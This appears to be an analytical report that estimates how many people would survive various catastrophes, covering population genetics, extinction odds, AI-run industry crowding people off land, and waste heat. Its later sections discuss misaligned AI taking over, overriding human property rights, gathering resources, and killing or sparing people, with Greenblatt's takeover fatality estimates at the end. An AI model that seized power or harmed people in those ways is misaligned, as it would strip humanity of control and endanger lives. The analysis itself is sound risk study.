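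Survivors would still need heat to work the metal. Smiths used charcoal for centuries before they used coal, and running water can drive mills and generators. Charcoal takes a great deal of woodland, which regrows slowly. But if the population stayed at 500 million because survivors lacked skills or peace rather than land, trees could grow on huge areas of abandoned farmland. Depleted fossil fuels therefore seem more likely to slow a recovery than to prevent one. The evidence is thin, because no society has industrialized on a large scale without fossil fuels. An AI-run industrial boom before the catastrophe could leave even less fuel.

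Crops cannot grow without phosphorus, and nothing can replace it. Farmers supply it as phosphate fertilizer. Farming does not destroy phosphorus the way burning destroys fuel, but survivors would find it harder to recover than metal because much of it washes into rivers and the sea. They could return manure, bones and crop waste to the fields, which would slow the loss but might not support modern yields.

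Soil damage is the most direct threat to the number of survivors, because it lowers K from the first harvest. Brander and Taylor describe how irrigation in ancient Mesopotamia brought salty groundwater up into the fields. By about 2000 BC, yields around the city of Ur had halved over roughly 300 years, and farmers needed twice as much seed to get those smaller harvests. By about AD 1200, people occupied only 5 or 6% of the region's formerly settled area.

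## Estimating whether small groups of survivors last

After a severe collapse, people would probably live in scattered groups wherever the land could still feed them. Equations that treat the population as one smoothly changing number don't work well for such groups, because a village of 60 can die out after one bad winter. To estimate the chance of human extinction from the number of survivors, an analyst has to estimate how many groups there are, how likely each one is to die out, and whether a single event could kill them all.

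### What makes a population too small

The minimum viable population is the smallest population with a given chance of lasting a given time. An estimate is of little use unless it specifies both the chance and the time, since a population with a 90% chance of lasting 50 years may have almost no chance of lasting 1,000.

Some of the danger to small groups is bad luck. If a band of ten people raises five children, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same sex. With 20 children, the chance is about 1 in 500,000. Adding a few more people gives less protection against bad weather and disease, which tend to affect everyone in a place at once. Very small groups may also have too few people to share the work or find partners. Each loss makes the next more likely, a process biologists call an extinction vortex.

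Inbreeding is slower. In a small population everyone soon shares ancestors, so more children inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant. The speed depends on the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one does. It is usually well below the number of people a census would count, because some people have no children and others have many. An uneven sex ratio lowers it too:

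Ne = 4MF ÷ (M + F)

M and F are the numbers of men and women who have children. A group with 10 such men and 90 such women has an effective size of only 36. The inbreeding added in each generation is then:

Increase in inbreeding = 1 ÷ (2Ne)

At an effective population size of 50, the rate of inbreeding is 1% per generation. After six or seven generations, the average person would be about as inbred as a child of first cousins. At an effective size of 10, reaching that level would take little more than one generation.

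### What the published thresholds guarantee

In 1980 Franklin proposed the 50/500 rule, under which a population needs an effective size of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, explains what each number is for. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook later proposed doubling both. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, notes that Jamieson and Allendorf still consider the original numbers sufficient.

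Comparing these thresholds with a number of survivors requires converting them into headcounts. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average effective size of 10–11% of the counted population across 102 species. The last column below uses 10%. The ratio for humans may well be higher, in which case fewer people would be enough.

| Threshold | Unit | What it is meant to secure | Approximate number of people |
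|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Effective size | Inbreeding rises by no more than 1% per generation | 500 |
| 100 | Effective size | Inbreeding costs no more than 10% of total fitness over five generations | 1,000 |
| 500 | Effective size | Enough genetic variation to adapt to new conditions | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | Effective size | The same, by the stricter standard | 10,000 |
| 100–1,000 | People, with a reasonable balance of the sexes | Enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, according to Rodriguez | 100–1,000 |

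The first four thresholds concern only genetics, so a group of 1,000 people could satisfy the 50 rule and still starve in its first winter. Estimates that include chance events tend to be higher. The study of freshwater fishes cites a review of 102 vertebrate populations in which the median minimum viable population was 5,816 adults and the mean was 7,316.

Rodriguez's range is therefore low for a minimum viable population in the full sense. A commenter on her study pointed out that the term normally covers both natural disasters and genetic diversity, and she considers the two separately. Another commenter traced her figures to a paper by the economist Robin Hanson and the work it cites, and argued that the true minimum was probably much lower, because badly inbred people could still have children and natural selection would gradually remove the worst gene variants.

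Rodriguez also doubts that a population below her range would be doomed. She cites today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who she says descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew by an average of roughly 1.3–1.7% a year. This is good evidence that a population can grow from a small number of founders, but much weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone, because these founders lived among much larger populations, with farms, markets and towns around them.

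Fast growth also limits genetic damage. A population with an effective size of 50 loses only about 1% of its genetic diversity in one generation, but would lose about 40% over 50 generations at that size. A group that shrinks to 100 people and then doubles every 30 years is therefore in much less genetic danger than one that stays at 100 for centuries.

### What happens to species that fall below 50

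Animals provide some evidence on how often very small populations recover. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) examined the 141 bird and mammal species that had fewer than 50 individuals in the wild at some point since 1950 and for which enough time had passed to judge the outcome. Of these, 39 went extinct, 69 stayed below 100 and 33 recovered to at least 100. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds in 1974 to at least 350 in the late 1990s, but had fallen below 250 by 2021.

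The outcome was strongly associated with whether people intervened directly, for example by controlling predators, providing food or moving animals.

| | Species | Recovered to at least 100 | Went extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct help | 51 | 31 (61%) | 6 (12%) |
| No direct help | 90 | 2 (2%) | 33 (37%) |

Smith and colleagues caution that conservationists did not choose species at random, so the table does not prove that intervention caused the difference. They may have helped the species that looked easiest to save. The pattern still suggests that small numbers alone don't doom a species, and that survival depends heavily on whether the original threat continues. Of the 37 species for which people tackled an outside threat, only two went extinct.

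Like the animals in the lower row, human survivors would have no keepers, but they could do for themselves much of what keepers do, such as storing food, isolating the sick and moving to better land. Most of the animals in that row also still faced whatever had reduced them to 50, while survivors of a brief catastrophe might not.

A species can also last a long time with little genetic diversity. *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck* (Chan, Anderson and Hadly, 2006) used ancient DNA to study a burrowing rodent in Patagonia. Its effective number of females fell by 99.7%, from about 95,000 to fewer than 300, but the species survived for at least 2,000 years afterwards.

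### Did human ancestors once number about 1,280?

A severe, temporary fall in population is called a bottleneck. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, claimed that human ancestors went through an extreme one between around 930,000 and 813,000 years ago, with about 1,280 breeding individuals. The team estimated that there were 58,600 to 135,000 breeding individuals before the bottleneck, according to Science News' *Extreme cold may have nearly wiped out human ancestors 900,000 years ago*.

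If the claim is right, a very small human population lasted for about 117,000 years, or nearly 4,900 generations. An effective size of 1,280 for that long would remove about 85% of the original genetic diversity, ignoring new mutations. The total population would have been larger, perhaps around 13,000 if the effective size was 10% of it.

Hu's team counted how many gene variants appeared once in the genomes of 3,154 living people, how many appeared twice, and so on. The pattern of these counts depends on past population sizes, so their program, FitCoal, searched for the population history that best fit it.

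But different histories can produce nearly the same count. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, used another program, mushi, to find a history that has no sharp bottleneck but would leave almost the same pattern as Hu's. When they ran FitCoal on the pattern from this milder history, it falsely detected a severe bottleneck. Two other methods roughly recovered the milder history from genomes simulated under it.

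Deng and colleagues also found it odd that Hu's team detected the bottleneck directly in African populations only. The ancestors of Africans and non-Africans separated less than 100,000 years ago, so both groups should show signs of an event 900,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that Hu's model fitted the data worse than a similar one without the bottleneck.

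Members of the original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the lead researchers' own institution, reported in its summary, *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), that FitCoal matched this average in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi was off by about two orders of magnitude. When the team simulated genomes with a bottleneck, FitCoal detected it but mushi did not. The team also reported no significant difference between the bottlenecks inferred for African and non-African populations.

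The reply answers the objection about African populations, if that result holds up. It also weakens Deng's test to the extent that the test relied on mushi's accuracy. But the main criticism was that FitCoal may report a bottleneck where none occurred, and showing that it detects real bottlenecks does not rule that out.

Fossil evidence has not settled the matter either. Zhou and colleagues argue that fossil and climate evidence fits the timing of the bottleneck. Ashton and Chris Stringer, in a commentary quoted in Popular Archaeology's *genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, note that humans were probably widespread inside and outside Africa at the time, so whatever caused the bottleneck had limited or short-lived effects on other human lineages. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* proposes instead that modern humans descend from two lineages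 that separated and later mixed, only one of which went through a sharp bottleneck.

The claim is too uncertain to use as a minimum for survival. Even if it is correct, it shows only that one population of that size lasted. Others just as small may have died out and left no descendants to study, so we can't estimate the odds of survival from this case.

### Rodriguez's cases with 90% and 99.99% dead

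In Rodriguez's second case, a nuclear war and the nuclear winter after it kill 90% of the world's 8 billion people and destroy much of the infrastructure, leaving 800 million alive. She expects famine and fighting to reduce this number to between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. Farming could continue in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and Central Africa. Elsewhere, people would have to fish or find other food for up to ten years.

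She also considers radiation. An older study estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. She puts present American and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which scales the estimate down to 7.5%. Many people live in an area that size, but fallout would not reach everyone.

Rodriguez judges extinction very unlikely in this case. One commenter, who took that to mean a 1–10% chance, thought even 1% was too high. The world had about 800 million people in 1750, and survivors would know how to get much better harvests than farmers did then.

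In the third case, war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000. Food would not be scarce at first. Even the supplies in shortest stock would in theory last the survivors at least 50 years, though most would spoil long before then. Instead, the survivors might be too scattered to form lasting communities. If they lived in 80,000 groups of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Groups of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area.

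Rodriguez thinks survivors would find each other within a generation, helped by roads, rivers, abandoned cities, working cars and perhaps radios. Her calculation assumes that they are looking for other people and ignores mountains and oceans. Fear of disease could keep groups apart, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid strangers for a generation.

She concludes that extinction is fairly unlikely in this case. She calls it "fairly likely" in one sentence of the study, but a commenter suggested this was a slip, since it contradicts her summary and later conclusion. She expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands in the following decades.

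Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of initial survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. She spent about an hour on each of the main questions in the third case, so this range is an informed guess. It is still far below the threshold for near extinction.

### The chance that every group dies out

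Rodriguez supports her judgment with a simple calculation. If there are n groups, each has the same chance p of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

P = pⁿ

She applies this to 8 million survivors and assumes, very pessimistically, that each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
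| 800 | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

People look safer in small groups here only because the table uses the same p in every row. A group of a million should be much harder to wipe out than a group of 10,000. Rodriguez herself finds 99% implausible for groups of 100,000 or more.

Very weak groups of survivors may do better by merging, but scattering is a good strategy for groups that can already look after themselves. If each of ten groups has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all ten do is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so merging helps if the combined group's risk is below 90%. If each has a 50% chance, merging helps only if the combined group's risk is below 0.1%.

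Even in the first row, only eight of the 800 groups survive on average. They have 80,000 people in total, which is already at the top of Rodriguez's range for the turning point. If each remaining group then faced another 99% risk, the chance of extinction over the two periods would be about 92%.

### When one cause can kill every group

The formula assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez gives reasons why they might nearly be. Groups would live far apart, travel would be difficult, and one might consist mostly of farmers and another mostly of lawyers. A contaminated well or a local drought would kill some groups but not others. However, she acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect everyone and that survivors everywhere might share the same shock and distrust. To the extent that groups fail together, her calculation underestimates the chance of extinction.

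The simplest correction adds a common cause, such as a disease that persists in wild animals or an adversary that hunts survivors. If c is the chance that such a cause kills every group, then:

P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The table uses the same 8 million survivors, with p still at 99%.

| Number of groups | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 80 | 44.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% | 55.8% |
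| 8 | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 93.8% |

With 800 groups, a c of 5% raises the chance of extinction from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 20. Almost all of that risk comes from the common cause, so dividing the survivors into 8,000 groups instead of 800 would hardly reduce it. With eight groups, c makes little difference because they would probably all die out anyway.

A common cause can have this effect even if it doesn't kill everyone. Suppose the climate after the catastrophe is equally likely to be harsh or mild, and each group's chance of dying out is 99.9% in the harsh climate and 98.1% in the mild one. The average is still 99%. But the chance that all 800 groups die out is about 45% in the harsh climate and almost zero in the mild one, which gives 22% overall. An analyst who is unsure how hard life would be should therefore not put a single average p into the formula.

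Nobody has a good way to measure c. The long record of human survival is some evidence that natural disasters rarely threaten people everywhere, but nearly all of that record predates nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens. The value of c also depends on where the survivors live. Rodriguez accepts that if nearly all of them lived in one region, such as part of Australia, a single natural disaster or attack could plausibly kill everyone.

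### Later disasters and a slow recovery

Rodriguez looks only about a generation ahead and sets aside both a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation that eventually end in extinction. One commenter objected that these were the main reasons to worry about a collapse. The chance of extinction could be low in the first few decades but much higher over the next thousand years.

Rodriguez thinks people who can barely feed themselves would struggle to use weapons of mass destruction. The commenter, who was particularly concerned about weapons, replied that this difficulty might last only a few months, years or decades, and that groups could regain access to these weapons before rebuilding treaties, stable governments or a balance of power. A partial collapse, in which some military systems still worked, might therefore be more dangerous than a complete one. Another commenter worried that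 survivors would live by scavenging, which would reward warlords and leave people without useful skills as supplies ran out.

The length of the recovery affects how long people would be exposed to these dangers. At a steady growth rate of g a year, the time needed to grow from 800,000 people to 8 billion is:

Years = ln(8 billion ÷ 800,000) ÷ ln(1 + g)

The population has to grow ten-thousandfold. The table shows how long this would take and the chance of avoiding extinction until then, if the risk is the same every year.

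| Growth per year | Years needed | Annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 | Annual extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 470 | 95% | 63% |
| 1% | About 930 | 91% | 40% |
| 0.1% | About 9,200 | 40% | 0.01% |

The annual risks are assumptions. A constant risk is probably too pessimistic for the later years, since a larger and more widespread population would be harder to wipe out, although new weapons could raise the risk.

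Cohen's population estimates imply that growth averaged roughly 0.07–0.13% a year from two thousand years ago to the early nineteenth century, so 0.1% is a typical preindustrial rate. A population of survivors with good tools and plenty of empty land could grow much faster, at least for a few centuries, but it could not reach 8 billion until people had rebuilt much of modern agriculture. At 1% growth a year, it would take about 650 years to get from 800,000 people to 500 million, the low estimate of how many people preindustrial farming could support. Further growth might then require new technology.

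In the illustrative case, the population settles near 500 million, more than 6,000 times the upper end of Rodriguez's turning point. That would make 50,000 groups of 10,000 people. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they would all die out independently would be effectively zero. The risk of extinction would then be almost exactly c, plus any risk from later disasters before the population recovered.

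## Estimating how AI industry would compete with people for land and energy

AI-run industry could crowd people out by outbidding them for the land, energy and materials they need to live. Unlike the scenarios estimated so far, this would not require an attack or a disaster, and it could happen during an economic boom. The number of survivors would depend on who owned the land, whether governments still looked after people, and how large the industry could grow before it reached a physical limit.

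### When people cannot afford to live

In a market economy, a person can survive if:

w + v + b ≥ c

Here w is wages, v is income from property, b is benefits or gifts, and c is the cost of subsistence. AI could lower w and raise c at the same time.

Wages could fall steeply. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it lasted five years, its purchase price would come to about 70 cents per hour of work. Power, computing and repairs would add to that, but few employers would pay a person much more than the robot's total hourly cost to do the same job.

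The rise in the cost of living is the subject of a Malthusian argument by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*. Thomas Malthus held that the supply of necessities limits population. Korinek and Stiglitz apply this to two populations, humans and AI systems, that compete for the same resources. Their argument has five premises:

1. People need scarce resources to survive and raise children.
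2. Humans do not or cannot own the most advanced AI systems, which act for themselves and gather resources because resources help with almost any goal.
3. AI keeps getting better at producing goods, so human labour loses ground.
4. AI also gets better at turning resources into more AI. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, while human biology has hardly changed.
5. Land and energy remain in limited supply, so a growing number of AI systems pushes up their prices.

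If all five hold and nobody intervenes, people eventually lose the competition with AI for land and energy. At first, AI would mostly bid for things people have little use for, such as silicon, and people would gain from cheaper goods. The competition would reach land and energy later, and by then many people would have little income except from what they owned.

Korinek and Stiglitz don't expect this competition to end in mass starvation. People now choose how many children to have, so the population would shrink if enough of them decided they could not afford the space and education they wanted for a family.

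The third premise is less damaging than it looks. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines took over all production, labour's share of income would fall sharply but total output would grow explosively, so wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI might find ways around each shortage as it arises, so the fifth premise may also fail for a time.

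The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. If people own the machines, their property income (v) rises as their wages fall. Korinek and Stiglitz think people could keep control of AI systems not much more intelligent than themselves, for instance by threatening to switch off the computers, but might be unable to control far more intelligent ones.

### Ownership, transfers and law

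People who don't own any AI systems already own nearly all the land. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a law against transferring it. If people could not sell their land or their rights to energy, rising prices would not hurt them, because they could go on using what they had. This would create a kind of human "reservation" in an economy run by AI.

The ban matters because owners would be tempted to sell. AI systems might earn more from the same land and so outbid any human buyer, and people may be less patient than AI systems. A farmer who accepted a huge sum could live well for years, but the farmer's grandchildren could be unable to buy the farm back.

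A ban protects owners, but billions of people own no farmland. One proposal is to give them a regular income that rises with the price of land and energy. If manufactured goods became almost free while food doubled in price, an ordinary price index might fall, and so would a benefit tied to it. Governments could pay for the income with a land tax, which would not reduce the amount of land available.

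The proposal could therefore avoid the Malthusian outcome in theory, but it relies on governments to enforce the rules. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that it also assumes highly intelligent AI systems would not use their power to override property rights.

### Why governments might stop protecting people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) challenges that reliance on government. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of the economy and pay for labour around 60%. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. If AI could do all of this work, those reasons would weaken, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

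The failures could reinforce one another. Companies that replaced workers with AI would grow richer and could lobby against laws to protect human jobs or incomes. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less to fear from angry citizens, and AI would give it better tools for influencing them. Firms and countries that kept people in charge might lose out to competitors that did not.

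Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people control a shrinking share of the economy but stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, so the survivor estimate is close to the whole population. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI may outbid them for land and energy, and firms may stop maintaining the supply chains for food and other necessities because human customers have so little to spend.

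"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction, but this is the least developed part of its case. The paper doesn't estimate how many people would die or how quickly, and a future where people lose power but live comfortably fits its theory about as well as one where they die. Feeding people might also take a tiny share of a much larger economy, though a government that doesn't need its citizens may not pay even that.

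Oil states give a rough idea of how governments treat people they don't depend on. Binder notes that rulers with oil money can ignore their people, and often do, and he warns that automation "could make every state a petrostate". But Norway spends its oil money on its citizens, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. If that explanation is right, laws that guarantee people an income would need to be in force before governments stopped depending on their people.

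*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is questionable if institutions are decaying. Chip factories and power grids need working courts, ports and governments, at least until machines can run everything, so a society that failed its people before then might also stop the AI industry's expansion.

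### How fast AI-run industry could grow

How fast AI industry expands determines how long people would have to respond. Binder estimates this speed from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the robots and computer chips needed to replace workers, then calculates how quickly the whole system could produce a copy of itself. He assumes that AI can do all human work but that no other technology improves.

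The answer is about a year. Growth is much slower today because new factories are useless without workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the investment replaces worn-out equipment. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* sets out the calculation and describes the result as in line with other estimates that assume full automation. One of these is Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 work on the industrial explosion for Forethought, a research group.

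His results vary with the assumptions. The doubling times below come from his growth rates.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, factories running at emergency levels | About 11 months |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | About 12 months |
| Electricity from today's solar panels instead of fossil fuels | About 17 months |
| Half of output consumed | About 20 months |
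| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, factories running at today's levels | Just over 2 years |

The second row uses a later estimate from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which counts delays industry by industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that, with future technology, very light solar panels built to last only a year could in theory double the energy supply every ten days to a month. This is an upper bound for the energy sector alone, and Binder thinks robots and chips might make the whole economy grow more slowly because their supply chains are long.

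These growth rates are for an economy already designed to copy itself, unlike today's. Binder expects electricity generation to double about four years after AI can do all human work, and to double again two years later. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, which is about 30 times present output.

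Chips could be another bottleneck. A commenter on Part 1 argued that chip-making is so complex, and its lead times so long, that extra spending might not speed it up enough. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that he had not studied the industry in detail and that his model might miss the problem because it groups chip-making into a larger sector.

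Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since people can use only so many cars. Others answered that the buyers need not be consumers, since rival states could use the output in an arms race, which has no natural end. This matters for human survival because an economy that produced only what people wanted would have little reason to take the land that feeds them.

A forum post introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes the fairest criticism, that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), examined nine counterarguments and found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but high confidence unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

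### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. For waste heat to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, energy use would have to grow 60-fold:

Doublings = log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) = log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9

Six doublings take about 140 years at 3% annual growth, and six years at one doubling a year. If Binder is right that the first two doublings would take six years in total, and each later one took a year, all six would take ten years.

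Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the warming, which in simplified form is:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + H/S)^¼ − 1]

H is waste heat, S is absorbed sunlight and T₀ is the Earth's average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C). The formula accounts for a warmer planet radiating more heat into space. It leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. To include them, the table also uses a common central estimate of climate sensitivity, 3°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, or about 0.8°C for each extra watt per square metre.

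| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 3% growth | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1% | 141 | 0.8°C | 2.0°C |
| 7 | 2.1% | 164 | 1.5°C | 4.1°C |
| 8 | 4.3% | 188 | 3.0°C | 8.1°C |
| 9 | 8.5% | 211 | 6.0°C | Over 8°C |
| 10 | 17% | 235 | 12°C | Over 8°C |
| 12 | 68% | 281 | 40°C | Over 8°C |

The last column stops at 8.1°C because a fixed sensitivity is unreliable for very large changes. All of this warming would be in addition to warming from greenhouse gases. Waste heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added, according to figures in Balbi and Lingam's study. After six doublings, waste heat would add about 2.5 watts per square metre.

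Balbi and Lingam consider three danger levels. Warming of about 6°C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and 12°C could make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could start to lose its water to space. Without climate feedbacks, energy use would have to double roughly nine, ten and twelve times to reach those levels. With feedbacks, the first two would come one or two doublings earlier. Carrying capacity would start to fall even earlier, because farming would suffer well before people died of heat.

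The two researchers conclude that energy growth of around 1% a year could make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. The table is consistent with that, since ten doublings at 1% growth take about 700 years. They also tested their formula against an earlier climate simulation of the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming from waste heat, compared with 0.44–0.54°C in the simulation, so if anything it underestimates the warming.

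Solar power heats the planet less, because much of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from the roughly 30% of sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, with perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, solar energy causes 30% as much warming as the same amount of nuclear or fossil energy. That delays each danger level by fewer than two doublings. With the other assumptions unchanged, black panels that converted only 20% of sunlight into electricity would add 1.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity, which is no improvement on nuclear or fossil energy.

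### Which limits would come first

An industry that ran on solar power would run out of land before heat became deadly. Part 4's figures imply that panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 300 times present energy use. The industry would reach that after a little over eight doublings. After six, it would need about a fifth of all land, nearly twice the area of today's cropland. It could start with deserts, but the seventh doubling would take another fifth, and some of that would probably be farmland or pasture.

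A shortage of materials might stop the expansion before then. Oil would run out first, and according to Part 1, building an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the reserves. Industry could switch to coal, but the carbon dioxide would cause severe warming long before waste heat mattered. It could also switch to solar and nuclear power, which would slow growth without ending it.

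The solar design in Part 4 would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 10¹⁴ watts, after little more than two doublings. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other panel designs may not need caesium. Copper is a more serious constraint. Binder's own figures suggest that it would run out at about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, when panels cover less than a third of the land, even using the larger estimate of the world's copper, which includes deposits not yet worth mining. He expects a shortage only when panels cover most of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, so a shortage is more likely to delay expansion than to stop it.

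Industry's need for cooling would protect people even less. Many machines can work in temperatures that would kill crops and people, so rising heat would probably harm humans before it stopped industry. An AI-run economy could also block some sunlight with particles in the air or shades in space. Cancelling the heat from six doublings would require blocking about 1% of sunlight, and cancelling the heat from ten would require blocking 17%, which would reduce the light available to crops and solar panels.

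Industry could avoid the heat limit by moving into space, as Balbi and Lingam suggest, where it could generate energy and get rid of heat without warming the Earth. But it would have to move early. If industry doubled every year, warming would reach 6°C only two or three years after waste heat came to rival today's greenhouse effect. The first space factories would also have to be built with materials and energy from Earth, and any power they sent back would add to the heat.

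Physical limits on industrial expansion exist, but none reliably takes effect before people are harmed. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists boiling the oceans among the ways that industrial expansion could kill people after a takeover, though whether an AI would give up resources to spare them is a separate question. While humans remain in charge, a political limit, such as a ban on building over farmland or a cap on energy use, is the most likely to work in time. Binder doubts that such restraint would last, because any country that allowed the expansion would soon be far richer and better armed than those that refused.

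### Fewer births or famine

In the survivor chain, crowding out makes the carrying capacity, K, fall over time. If industry starts with a share q of the land that feeds people, and its holdings double every T years, then after t years:

K(t) = K₀ × (1 − q × 2^(t/T))

In the illustrative case, the carrying capacity (K) is 500 million people after the famine, and AI-run industry survives with 1% of the productive land and keeps growing. After three doublings it holds 8% and K is still 460 million, so the danger is easy to miss. K falls below the near-extinction threshold of 410 million after just over four doublings and reaches zero before the seventh. If industry doubles every year, K crosses the threshold in about four years and reaches zero in about seven. At 3% growth a year, it takes about 98 and 156 years.

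Growth at 3% might leave enough time for the gentler decline that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. If women had an average of 1.5 children, as in many rich countries today, the population would eventually shrink by about 1.1% a year. If we ignore age structure, a population starting at 500 million would then stay below K for nearly 150 years. At one doubling a year, smaller families would make almost no difference. After five years the land could feed 340 million people, but about 470 million would still be alive, so about 130 million would starve unless they got food from elsewhere.

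Forecasts based on deaths could miss a slow population decline. At 1.1% a year, a population of 8.2 billion would take about 270 years to fall to 410 million. It would shrink by only about 5% in any five-year period, which is below Metaculus's 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

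## Estimating survivors when AI stays in control

When AI systems hold all the power, the condition of the land is a much weaker guide to how many people survive. The estimate depends instead on the systems' goals, whether they still need human workers, and how much they would give up by letting people live.

Animals under human control show why. The world has about a billion cattle because people breed them for meat and milk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910 because people needed fewer horses after cars arrived, not because pasture had run out. Many of the remaining horses had owners who were fond of them. An 80% fall in the human population would leave 1.64 billion people.

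As a rough rule, an AI in full control lets people live if:

L + V > C + R

An AI that stays in control would have reason to keep people alive if L + V > C + R. L is the value of their labour to the AI, V is how much it values their survival for any other reason, C is the value of the resources needed to keep them alive, and R is the expected loss from them fighting back. Carrying capacity affects only C. A small change in V can reverse this inequality for everyone at once, so the number of survivors may jump between almost all and none.

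### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. He guessed about half of the people now alive, on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he explained his reasoning in enough detail to check.

He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if it kills every human within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if their minds are altered against their will so drastically that they become someone else, but not if they accept "uploading", or having their brain copied into a computer. His count of survivors could therefore be higher than the number of living human bodies.

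Greenblatt considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Average share of people who die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 25% | 5% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | No average given, but an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The figures in the middle row apply if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. They include deaths from failed takeover attempts along the way, and killings afterwards by an AI that doesn't yet feel secure. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. Weaker AI systems would probably kill more people, because they would find it harder to take over without doing so. More rogue systems would also raise the chance that at least one gained from mass killing, for instance by starting a pandemic. But an AI might avoid killing to keep human allies while it still needed them.

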